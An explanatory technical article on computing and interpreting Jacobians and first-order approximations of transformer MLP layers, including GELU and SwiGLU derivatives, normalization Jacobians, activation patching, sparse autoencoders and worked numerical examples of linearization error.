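# Jacobians and local linearization of transformer MLP layers

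## Why MLP layers are linearized at all

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Its input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and it represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors pass through alternating attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers carry information from one token position to another. MLP layers work on each position separately. They map the vector to a larger set of hidden neurons, apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, and map the result back. The model then uses the last vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

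Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network computes its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes this work as breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. A linear map is easy to break into parts because its output for a sum of inputs is the sum of its outputs for each input alone. Much of a transformer is linear, or becomes linear with one simple trick. The MLP layers are the exception, and they hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021). Linearizing an MLP layer means replacing it with a linear map that matches it at or near one particular input.

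### The parts that are already linear

Every attention and MLP layer adds its output to a running vector at each token position, the residual stream. After $L$ pairs of layers the vector at one position is therefore a plain sum,

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l),$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector (its embedding) and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the $l$-th attention and MLP layers. A logit is the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector for the candidate token, so it splits into one number per layer, and the numbers add up to the logit. The same additivity links layers to each other. Multiplying the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a later one shows how strongly the later layer responds to what the early one added, however many layers lie between. One complication is layer normalization, a rescaling of the vector before each layer.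 Its scale factor depends on the input, and Elhage and colleagues treat the step as linear only up to that factor.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. The output of one head at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ are fixed weights. The entries $A_{ij}$ of the attention pattern set how much position $j$ contributes to the head's output at position $i$. The head computes $A$ from the vectors $x_j$ through the softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights summing to one, so its output is not linear in those vectors. It would be linear if $A$ were constant. Elhage and colleagues therefore use a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record every attention pattern, then run it again with the recorded patterns in place of newly computed ones. In a model without MLP layers, the logits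 of the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

This frozen-attention view reproduces the head's output exactly at the recorded input, but it omits part of how the output changes when the input changes. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) gives the full derivative of attention, which has one term for the change in the vectors under the old pattern and another for the change in the pattern itself. Freezing the pattern drops the second term. A researcher who freezes the patterns can trace what a head moves between positions, but needs a separate analysis to explain why the pattern is what it is.

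### One neuron without a fixed weight

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, writes the MLP layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in the standard form

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}} .$$

The vector inside the brackets holds the neurons' pre-activations, and $\sigma$ acts on each of them separately. In GPT-2, $\sigma$ is GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without $\sigma$, the two weight matrices would multiply into one, $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$, which would give the effect of each input direction on each output direction for every text.

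A single neuron is enough to show why no such table exists for the real layer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a small hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where one neuron responds to the combination. As an illustration, suppose the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2n + 2p - 3)$, where $n$ is 1 if "Nobel" is present and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is defined the same way for "Peace". The pre-activation is −3 with neither word and −1 with only one, so the output is 0 in either case. When both words are present, the pre-activation and output are both 1, which raises the logit of "Prize".

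The weight from "Nobel" to "Prize" depends on whether "Peace" is present. Adding "Nobel" raises the output by 1 if it is and does nothing if it isn't, so neither 1 nor 0 is the weight in general. In real networks, the method in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) finds no connections through an MLP layer that stay the same from one input to the next. The paper's remedy is to train a wider substitute for the layer, called a transcoder, whose hidden units are sparse enough to study one by one.

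The neuron is a toy example, and real MLP layers may make little use of their nonlinearity. Balogh tested this by fitting one fixed linear map (plus a constant) to each layer and replacing the layer with it. The resulting increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, varied widely. In GPT-2 Medium, it ranged from 1.6% at the least affected of the layers tested to 12.3% at the last. In Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, it was 1.9% for layer 10 and 513% for layer 0. Balogh concludes that most MLP computation is nearly linear and that every model has middle layers where the increase is under 4%. The reported figures don't quite support this, since the smallest increase among the layers tested was 8.6% in Pythia-160M and 7.4% in Pythia-1B. These are also small models by current standards.

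Whether a token needs the MLP's nonlinearity depends on its context. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need it at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, then looked for them in other Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that appeared often enough to judge, only 47 still needed it, and the per-token degradation from linearizing the layer was almost uncorrelated between the two sets of articles ($r = 0.041$). A single linear map for all texts will therefore fail on some inputs that no word list can identify in advance, which is a reason to build a separate map at each input of interest. *Observable Propagation* (2023) does this by replacing both MLP layers and layer normalizations with first-order Taylor approximations.

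### The mathematics of a local linear map

For a function of one number, the derivative is the slope of its graph at a point:

$$f'(x) = \lim_{\delta \to 0} \frac{f(x+\delta) - f(x)}{\delta}.$$

Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, also state it in a form closer to how interpretability researchers use it: $f(x+\delta)$ equals $f(x) + f'(x)\delta$ plus an error that shrinks faster than $\delta$ does. A function with many inputs and many outputs has one slope for each pair, and the Jacobian is the matrix that collects them,

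$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

The Jacobian $J$ of an MLP layer in GPT-2 Medium contains about a million slopes, one for each pair of its 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs. $J$ is the product of the layer's two weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix of the slopes of the neurons' activation functions between them. The activation slopes depend on the input, so $J$ does too.

The first-order Taylor approximation uses the Jacobian at a chosen input $x_0$ to predict the output after a displacement $\delta$:

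$$f(x_0 + \delta) \approx f(x_0) + J(x_0)\,\delta .$$

Strictly, the right-hand side is an affine map of the input. A linear map has the form $Ax$ and sends zero to zero, while an affine map $Ax + b$ adds a constant. For example, $f(x) = x^2$ has slope 6 at $x_0 = 3$, so its tangent map there is $6x - 9$. At $x = 3$ this gives the correct value, 9, while the linear part $6x$ alone gives 18. The constant $-9$ doesn't multiply any input, so anyone dividing the output among the inputs has to decide how to treat it.

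How quickly the approximation goes wrong depends on the second derivatives. For one output $f_i$ they form the Hessian,

$$H_{jk} = \frac{\partial^2 f_i}{\partial x_j\, \partial x_k},$$

and the next term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, measures the curvature along the displacement. An off-diagonal entry of $H$ records how the slope for one input changes as another input moves, which is the "Nobel" and "Peace" problem in miniature. With ReLU the Hessian is zero except where a pre-activation crosses zero, so the tangent map is exact up to that crossing and can be badly wrong beyond it. GELU spreads the bend over a range of pre-activations around zero, and the error builds up gradually.

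A matrix of a million entries is hard to inspect, and the singular value decomposition puts it into a more useful order:

$$J = U S V^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular input directions, and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular output directions. The diagonal matrix $S$ holds the singular values, the factors by which $J$ stretches each input direction when mapping it to its output direction. If the largest singular value is 5, an input step of length 1 changes the linear prediction by at most 5, and a step along the matching column of $V$ changes it by exactly 5. When a few singular values are much larger than the rest, a few directions describe nearly everything the map does.

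### Activation patching and sparse autoencoders

Calculus leaves open which displacements are worth studying. In practice many of them come from two tools.

Activation patching replaces one internal activation with its value from another prompt, reruns the model and measures the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs: a clean run whose activations the researcher stores, a corrupted run on an altered prompt, and a patched run on the altered prompt with one stored activation put back. If, for example, putting back one MLP layer's output from "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes the model answer "Paris" to "The Colosseum is in", that output carries information about the landmark. A common score is

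$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $LD$ is the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 that it restored the clean answer in full.

The direction of the patch matters. Putting "Nobel" alone into a run that has neither word leaves the toy neuron at zero, whereas removing "Nobel" from a run that has both words switches the neuron off. More generally, Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. *Weight Patching* (2026) still uses the clean-and-corrupted procedure as its reference template. The procedure needs a separate run for every activation tested, which attribution patching avoids by estimating the same effects from gradients.

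The other tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), supplies directions to move along. Single neurons make poor units of explanation because, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, they tend to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a small trained network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and each $f_i(x)$ is its strength, which is zero or positive. The $f_i$ are the SAE's latents, often called features. Training minimizes the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found, for example, a latent that responds to mentions and descriptions of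 the Golden Gate Bridge. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionary may miss up to 35% of it.

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train one SAE on an MLP layer's inputs and another on its outputs. This gives sparse latents on both sides of the layer but doesn't show which input latents drive which output latents. Because the layer is nonlinear, the obvious way to relate them is to approximate it locally with its Jacobian.

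### Three questions for one linear map

Researchers use local linear maps to find out how a small change in the input would affect the output, how a large replacement would affect it, and how much each input contributes to the current output. These questions are easy to confuse, and a map that answers one may not answer the others.

In the toy neuron with both words present, the slope for a word differs from the effect of removing it. The slope with respect to "Nobel" is 2, which is correct for a small change. Removing "Nobel" altogether lowers the output by only 1, because ReLU cuts off the rest of the fall, so the tangent map overstates the effect of removal by a factor of two. The tangent map divides the output of 1 into 2 for "Nobel", 2 for "Peace" and −3 for the constant. Removing either word alone lowers the output by 1, so the two removal effects add up to 2, which is more than the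 whole output.

A different linear map can remove the constant, but its slope is then wrong. If we write $x^2$ as $x \cdot x$ and freeze one factor at its current value of 3, we get the map $3x$. It gives exactly 9 with no constant left over, which is what we want when dividing up an output, but its slope is 3 and the true slope is 6. If the input jumps to 5, the true value is 25, while the tangent map predicts 21 and the frozen map predicts 15. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same difference in whole transformers. The ordinary Jacobian multiplied by the input does not reproduce the model's output, but a "detached" Jacobian, computed with the nonlinear terms held at their current values, reproduces it almost exactly. The detached Jacobian must be recomputed for every input sequence.

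These gaps also occur in attention heads, not just in toy functions. Some heads have backups that take over when the original head is disabled, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 0.7 of the lost contribution. Such a head's contribution to the logit is more than three times the drop that removing it would cause. Elhage and colleagues point to a gap between the effects of small and large changes in heads that copy a repeated sequence. When such a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the softmax is saturated and the gradient through the attention pattern is close to zero. A gradient method therefore gives little credit to the preceding token, even though that token led the head to the right place.

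## The Jacobian of one MLP layer, step by step

A small step $\delta$ in the input of a plain MLP layer passes through three stages. The first weight matrix changes the pre-activations $z = W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}\delta$. Each neuron's output then changes by roughly its slope $\sigma'(z_i)$ times the change in $z_i$. The second weight matrix turns those changes into a change in the layer's output. Multiplying the three stages gives the Jacobian,

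$$J(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma'(z))\,W_{\text{in}},$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(\sigma'(z))$ is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive the same matrix from a Taylor expansion of the neurons. The output bias doesn't appear in $J$ because it is the same for every input. The input bias matters only because it shifts $z$, and the slopes depend on $z$.

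### One rank-one matrix per neuron

The same product can be written as a sum over neurons:

$$J(x) = \sum_i \sigma'(z_i)\; w^{\text{out}}_i \,(w^{\text{in}}_i)^{\top}.$$

Here $w^{\text{in}}_i$ is row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$, the input direction that neuron $i$ responds to, and $w^{\text{out}}_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, the direction the neuron adds to the output. Their outer product is a rank-one matrix that maps an input step to $w^{\text{out}}_i$ scaled by the step's dot product with $w^{\text{in}}_i$. GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, so the Jacobian of one layer is a weighted sum of 4,096 such matrices.

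The rank-one matrices depend only on the weights, so they are the same for every text, and only the slopes that multiply them change. If a neuron has the same slope at two inputs, it contributes nothing to the difference between the two Jacobians, even if its outputs are very different. Each entry of $J$ is a sum over all the neurons, so an entry near zero may mean that no neuron connects that input to that output, or that several large contributions cancel. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look at the individual terms.

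For ReLU the slope is 1 when the pre-activation is positive and 0 when it is negative. The Jacobian is then a plain sum over the active neurons. (ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, and software substitutes a fixed value, usually 0.)

GELU is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With $\varphi$ for the normal density, the product rule gives the slope

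$$\sigma'(z) = \Phi(z) + z\,\varphi(z),$$

as *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) also derives. The slope is close to 0 for very negative pre-activations, ½ at zero and close to 1 for very positive ones, but it doesn't stay between 0 and 1. Its own derivative is $\varphi(z)(2 - z^2)$, so it reaches its extremes at $z = \pm\sqrt{2}$, where it equals about 1.129 and −0.129. GELU falls slightly below zero on the negative side and has its minimum near $z = -0.75$. Below that point the slope is negative. The slopes at $z$ and $-z$ always add up to 1, so above $z = 0.75$ the slope is greater than 1.

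A negative slope reverses the sign of a neuron's contribution. If the neuron's input and output weights are both positive, a small increase in the input lowers the output. The effect is weak because the slope never goes below −0.129, but reading the signs of connections from the weights alone gives the wrong sign for these neurons.

### A worked example

Take a GELU layer with two inputs, three neurons, two outputs and no biases:

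$$W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pre-activations are $W_{\text{in}}x = (1, -1, 2)$, and each neuron has these values:

| Neuron | $z$ | $\mathrm{GELU}(z)$ | Slope $\sigma'(z)$ | $z\,\sigma'(z)$ | $\mathrm{GELU}(z) - z\,\sigma'(z)$ |
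|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8413 | 1.0833 | 1.0833 | −0.2420 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.1587 | −0.0833 | 0.0833 | −0.2420 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.9545 | 1.0852 | 2.1705 | −0.2160 |

The first output is neuron 1 plus neuron 3, and the second is neuron 2 minus neuron 3, so $f(x) \approx (2.796, -2.113)$. The Jacobian is the sum of three rank-one matrices:

$$J \approx 1.0833\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - 0.0833\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 1.0852\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.169 & -1.085 \\ -1.085 & 1.002 \end{pmatrix}.$$

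The Jacobian is symmetric here only because $W_{\text{out}}$ is the transpose of $W_{\text{in}}$. Two of the three GELU slopes are above 1 and the other is negative, so slopes outside the range from 0 to 1 are not unusual.

The Jacobian approximates the effect of a small step well. Raising the first input from 1 to 1.1 should change the output by (0.217, −0.109), which is 0.1 times the first column of $J$. The true change is (0.217, −0.108).

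### The constant term of the tangent map

Multiplying the Jacobian by the input itself gives $Jx \approx (3.254, -2.087)$, which is not $f(x)$. The difference is the constant term of the tangent map, like the −9 in the tangent to $x^2$. For an input $x'$ near $x$, the map is

$$f(x) + J(x' - x) = Jx' + c, \qquad c = f(x) - Jx.$$

In the example, applying $W_{\text{out}}$ to the three numbers in the last column of the table gives $c \approx (-0.458, -0.026)$. Each number is $\mathrm{GELU}(z) - z\,\sigma'(z)$, which simplifies to $-z^2\varphi(z)$ for a GELU neuron. This is the height at which the tangent to the GELU curve at $z$ crosses the vertical axis. Its size never exceeds about 0.294, and it is zero at $z = 0$ and approaches zero as $z$ moves far from it. A real layer, however, adds up thousands of these numbers, each multiplied by its neuron's output weights.

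The constant $c$ depends on the point $x$ where we take the tangent, so it is not a fixed baseline that the layer adds to every input. In the example, the layer outputs exactly zero when its input is zero, while the tangent map outputs $c$ there.

In a layer with biases the constant has three parts:

$$c = b_{\text{out}} + W_{\text{out}}\big[\sigma'(z) \odot b_{\text{in}}\big] + W_{\text{out}}\big[\sigma(z) - \sigma'(z) \odot z\big],$$

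where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The last part is zero for ReLU, because an active neuron has $\sigma(z) = z$ and slope 1, and an inactive one has output and slope 0. A ReLU layer without biases therefore satisfies $f(x) = Jx$ exactly. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, attributes this observation to work by Mohan and colleagues on image-denoising networks, where it holds through many layers at once. Even there the Jacobian changes from one image to another.

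### Gated MLPs

Many open models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, use a gated MLP called SwiGLU, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed it along with several relatives and left out the biases. The layer has two input matrices, $G$ for the gate and $U$ for the linear branch:

$$f(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big[\sigma(Gx) \odot Ux\big].$$

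In SwiGLU, $\sigma$ is the SiLU function, $\sigma(g) = g/(1 + e^{-g})$, which looks much like GELU.

Write $g_i$ and $u_i$ for the $i$-th entries of $Gx$ and $Ux$. The hidden value of neuron $i$ is $\sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, and a small step in the input changes both factors. By the product rule,

$$J(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{diag}(\sigma'(Gx) \odot Ux)\,G + \mathrm{diag}(\sigma(Gx))\,U\big].$$

The term with $U$, which Adila and colleagues call the value path, is the change in the linear branch with the gate held fixed. The term with $G$, which they call the gate path, is the change in the gate with the linear branch held fixed.

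Suppose one neuron has $g = 2$ and $u = -3$. SiLU gives a gate of 1.762 with slope 1.091, so the hidden value is −5.285. A small increase in $u$ raises the hidden value by 1.762 times as much. A small increase in $g$ changes it by $1.091 \times (-3) = -3.272$ times as much, because $u$ is negative and the gate multiplying it grows. At $g = 0$ the gate is zero, so the hidden value is zero and doesn't change with $u$. It still changes with $g$ at a rate of $u/2$, because SiLU has slope ½ there.

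Two properties of the plain MLP are gone. A GELU neuron's slope cannot exceed 1.129, whereas the gate path has $u$ as a factor and no upper limit. The input direction of a neuron is also no longer fixed. Each neuron still contributes one rank-one matrix, with the same output direction for every text, but its input direction is now

$$\sigma'(g_i)\,u_i\,G_i + \sigma(g_i)\,U_i,$$

where $G_i$ and $U_i$ are the $i$-th rows of the two matrices. This mixture turns as the input changes. In a plain MLP one can list in advance what each neuron responds to and look up only the slope. With a gated neuron the direction itself has to be recomputed.

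The constant term changes too. Multiplying the Jacobian by $x$ gives

$$Jx = f(x) + W_{\text{out}}\big[\sigma'(Gx) \odot Gx \odot Ux\big].$$

The value path alone, multiplied by the input, reproduces the output exactly, which is why methods that freeze the gates keep only that path. For the neuron with $g = 2$ and $u = -3$, the value path gives the true hidden value, −5.285, and the gate path adds −6.545, so the total is more than twice the true value. If $\sigma$ is ReLU, $Jx$ is exactly $2f(x)$ and the constant term of the tangent map is $-f(x)$. The linear part of the tangent map is much further from the output here than in the plain GELU example.

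Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, used the gated formula to measure how strongly each MLP layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model stretches small changes. The largest singular value of $J$ was above 1 in every layer. The average squared stretch over all directions (the sum of the squared entries of $J$, divided by the number of inputs) was above 1 in all but the first few layers. They also estimated this average without computing any Jacobian, from the sizes of the three weight matrices and the mean squares of the two diagonal factors, $\sigma(Gx)$ and $\sigma'(Gx) \odot Ux$. The estimate, which ignores correlations between the rows of the weight matrices, followed the measured values closely except in the second and third layers, where a few outlier tokens raised the measured mean.

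### The normalization in front

The MLP's input is a normalized copy of the residual stream, so by the chain rule, the Jacobian of the MLP's output with respect to the residual stream is the MLP's Jacobian at the normalized input, multiplied on the right by the Jacobian of the normalization.

RMSNorm divides a vector of $d$ entries by its root mean square,

$$N(x) = \frac{x}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{|x|}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

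A step in entry $x_j$ changes the numerator directly, and it changes $r$ at the rate $x_j/(dr)$. The quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial N_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{r} - \frac{x_i x_j}{d\,r^3},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Since $d\,r^2 = |x|^2$, the full matrix is

$$J_N(x) = \frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{x x^{\top}}{|x|^2}\right).$$

Because of the factor $1/r$, a step of a given length changes the normalized copy less when the residual stream vector is long. The bracket is a projection that removes the part of the step along $x$ and keeps the perpendicular part. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) calls RMSNorm a "radial filter" for this reason. A step along $x$ has no effect, even beyond first order, unless it carries the vector through zero, because $x$ and $2x$ have the same normalized copy.

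Real implementations add a small constant $\varepsilon$ under the square root and multiply each entry by a learned scale $\gamma_i$. With both included, the Jacobian in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) is

$$\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\left(\frac{1}{r}I - \frac{x x^{\top}}{d\,r^3}\right), \qquad r = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}|x|^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

The part along $x$ no longer cancels completely. A fraction $\varepsilon/r^2$ of it survives, which is negligible unless the vector is very short.

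The input of the worked example has a root mean square of exactly 1, so RMSNorm leaves it unchanged and the output is still (2.796, −2.113). The Jacobian is quite different:

$$J\,J_N \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.169 & -1.085 \\ -1.085 & 1.002 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.542 & 0.542 \\ -0.042 & -0.042 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by $x = (1, -1)$ gives zero, so the constant term of the tangent map is the entire output. The same happens in a layer of any size when $\varepsilon$ is negligible. The projection removes only one direction out of a thousand or more, but that direction is $x$, the input we multiply the Jacobian by.

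The projection arises because $r$ varies with the input. *Transforming Rank* (2026) isolates this effect by comparing RMSNorm with a version that treats $r$ as a constant when taking derivatives. The outputs are identical, but the Jacobian of the constant-$r$ version is $I/r$, which removes no direction. LayerNorm, the older normalization used in GPT-2, first subtracts the mean of the entries, so adding the same number to every entry also has no effect on the output.

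The MLP's output is added to the residual stream, so the Jacobian from the stream before the layer to the stream after it is $I + J J_N$. As Jaca and colleagues point out, the identity term preserves changes along $x$, which the normalization removes from the MLP's input.

Models differ in where they place the normalizations. Gemma 3 has an RMSNorm on either side of the MLP, according to *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026), so its layer Jacobian needs a third factor on the left for the normalization after the MLP. For Llama, Mistral and some other models, the same paper omits the Jacobian of the normalization before the MLP, because including it either made no difference or made training slightly less stable. This shortcut is reasonable for a training signal, but the result is not the derivative of the layer with respect to the residual stream.

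### Using the Jacobian without forming it

Most questions about a layer need only a product with the Jacobian. The effect of one displacement $v$ on all outputs is the Jacobian-vector product $Jv$. For a plain MLP we can compute it from right to left,

$$Jv = W_{\text{out}}\big[\sigma'(z) \odot (W_{\text{in}}v)\big],$$

so that every intermediate result is a vector. In the worked example with $v = x$, the first product is (1, −1, 2), multiplying by the slopes gives (1.0833, 0.0833, 2.1705), and $W_{\text{out}}$ turns this into (3.254, −2.087) without any use of the $2 \times 2$ matrix.

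The opposite question is how sensitive one output quantity is to every input. If $q$ is the direction of interest in the output, such as the direction that raises the logit of "Prize", the answer is the vector-Jacobian product

$$q^{\top}J = \big[(q^{\top}W_{\text{out}}) \odot \sigma'(z)^{\top}\big]\,W_{\text{in}}.$$

Backpropagation computes vector-Jacobian products. One such product gives the gradient of a single score with respect to all input coordinates, whereas Jacobian-vector products would need one run per coordinate.

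For a layer with $d$ inputs and outputs and $m$ neurons, the number of multiplications (ignoring the cheap entrywise steps) is as follows.

| Computation | Multiplications | In GPT-2 Medium ($d = 1{,}024$, $m = 4{,}096$) |
|---|---|---|
| Output $f(x)$ | $2dm$ | 8.4 million |
| $Jv$, slopes already known | $2dm$ | 8.4 million |
| $q^{\top}J$, slopes already known | $2dm$ | 8.4 million |
| Full matrix $J$ | $d^2m$ | 4.3 billion |

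Either product takes about as much compute as running the layer once more, and the full matrix takes 512 times as much as one product. *SCALAR* (2025) notes that a program can store a diagonal matrix as a vector, so the slopes add almost no compute. A gated MLP has three weight matrices instead of two, so the output and both products take $3dm$ multiplications each. Multiplying the normalization's Jacobian by a vector takes only one dot product with $x$, a subtraction and a rescaling, so the compute grows with $d$ rather than $d^2$.

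Automatic differentiation software computes both products without hand-written formulas. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) uses the PyTorch function `torch.func.jvp`, which returns the output and the Jacobian-vector product from a single call. The function can compute both together, one layer at a time, and discard intermediate values as it goes. A vector-Jacobian product runs backwards from the output, so the program has to store every layer's pre-activations or recompute them. With many layers and long texts, memory can become the main constraint.

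One can also estimate $Jv$ without derivatives by running the layer at $x$ and at $x + hv$ for a small $h$, then dividing the difference between the outputs by $h$. Rounding makes this estimate unreliable when $h$ is too small. Jaca and colleagues ran their model with 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.0005 apart between 0.5 and 1. When they made the initial change small enough, the change in later layers stopped shrinking and levelled off at about 0.0005. The exact products avoid this error because they don't require subtracting two nearly equal outputs.

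Alternating the two products also gives the largest singular value of a matrix too big to store. Starting from a random vector $v$, one computes $Jv$, multiplies the result by $J^{\top}$, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. The vector turns towards the input direction that $J$ stretches most. Jaca and colleagues used 50 rounds of this for attention, whose Jacobian links every token to every other. For 1,000 tokens with 1,000 entries each, that Jacobian would have a trillion entries. MLP layers treat each token separately, so for these they computed the full Jacobian for each token.

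Computing the full matrix is worthwhile when someone needs all of its singular vectors or wants to inspect many entries. If only a small block of entries is needed, a formula for that block can take much less compute. For example, Farnik and colleagues computed the Jacobian between active SAE latents with three matrix products instead of one backward pass per active latent.

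## How far an input can move before the linear approximation fails

In the three-neuron example, the Jacobian predicted the effect of a step of 0.1 almost exactly. Activation patching usually moves an activation much further, as does steering, which adds a vector large enough to change the model's output. The linear approximation's error then depends on how far each neuron moves along its activation curve and, in a deep model, on how later layers transform the change.

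### The error of one neuron

A displacement $\delta$ of the layer's input changes a neuron's pre-activation by $\Delta = w \cdot \delta$, where $w$ is the neuron's input weight vector. The neuron's new output is

$$\sigma(z + \Delta) = \sigma(z) + \sigma'(z)\,\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma''(z)\,\Delta^2 + \dots$$

The tangent map keeps the first two terms, so its leading error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(z)\,(w \cdot \delta)^2 .$$

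Halving the displacement divides this error by four. A displacement perpendicular to $w$ causes no error at all, however long it is.

For GELU, $\sigma''(z) = \varphi(z)(2 - z^2)$. This has its maximum of 0.798 at $z = 0$, crosses zero at $\pm\sqrt{2}$, falls to −0.108 at $\pm 2$, and is close to zero beyond $\pm 4$. Because $|\sigma''|$ never exceeds 0.798, the linear approximation's error for a GELU neuron is at most about $0.4\,\Delta^2$ for a move of any length.

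The curvature at the starting point can be a poor guide to the error when the move is long. A neuron at $z = 4$ sits on a nearly straight part of the curve. If it moves to $z = -2$, the leading-error formula gives an error of about 0.03, but the true error is 1.96. The formula uses only the curvature at $z = 4$, so it misses the bend around zero. ReLU is the extreme case because all its curvature is at zero. Once the pre-activation changes sign, the error equals how far it has moved past zero, so pushing an active neuron from 1 to −3 gives an error of 3. Along a direction $u$ of length 1, the pre-activation reaches zero after a distance of $|z| / |w \cdot u|$, provided the move takes it toward zero.

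Gated neurons have another source of error. If the displacement changes the gate's pre-activation $g$ by $a$ and the linear branch $u$ by $b$, the leading error is

$$\sigma'(g)\,ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(g)\,u\,a^2 .$$

The first term comes from multiplying the two branches, and it remains even where the gate function is linear. For the SwiGLU neuron with $g = 2$ and $u = -3$, raising both by 0.5 changes the hidden value by −0.491, but the Jacobian predicts −0.755. The error is more than half of the true change, partly because the two first-order effects have opposite signs and partially cancel.

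### When the errors add up

The second weight matrix combines the neurons' errors into an error of the whole layer:

$$e(\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \sigma''(z_i)\,(w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot \delta)^2\; w^{\text{out}}_i .$$

The squared factors are never negative, so errors from different neurons can cancel only through the signs of the curvatures and the directions of the output weights. If $n$ neurons make errors of similar size, the length of the summed error grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$ when the errors point in unrelated directions and as $n$ when they point the same way.

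The example layer shows both cancellation and reinforcement. Its input is $(1, -1)$, and we lower the first entry by 0.2 and then by 2. Neuron 2 doesn't depend on the first entry, so only neurons 1 and 3 contribute to the error.

| | $\delta = (-0.2, 0)$ | $\delta = (-2, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change predicted by the tangent map | (−0.434, 0.217) | (−4.337, 2.170) |
| True change | (−0.430, 0.219) | (−2.954, 1.954) |
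| Error of neuron 1 (true minus predicted) | 0.0058 | 1.167 |
| Error of neuron 3 (true minus predicted) | −0.0021 | 0.216 |
| Length of the error divided by length of the true change | 0.9% | 39.5% |

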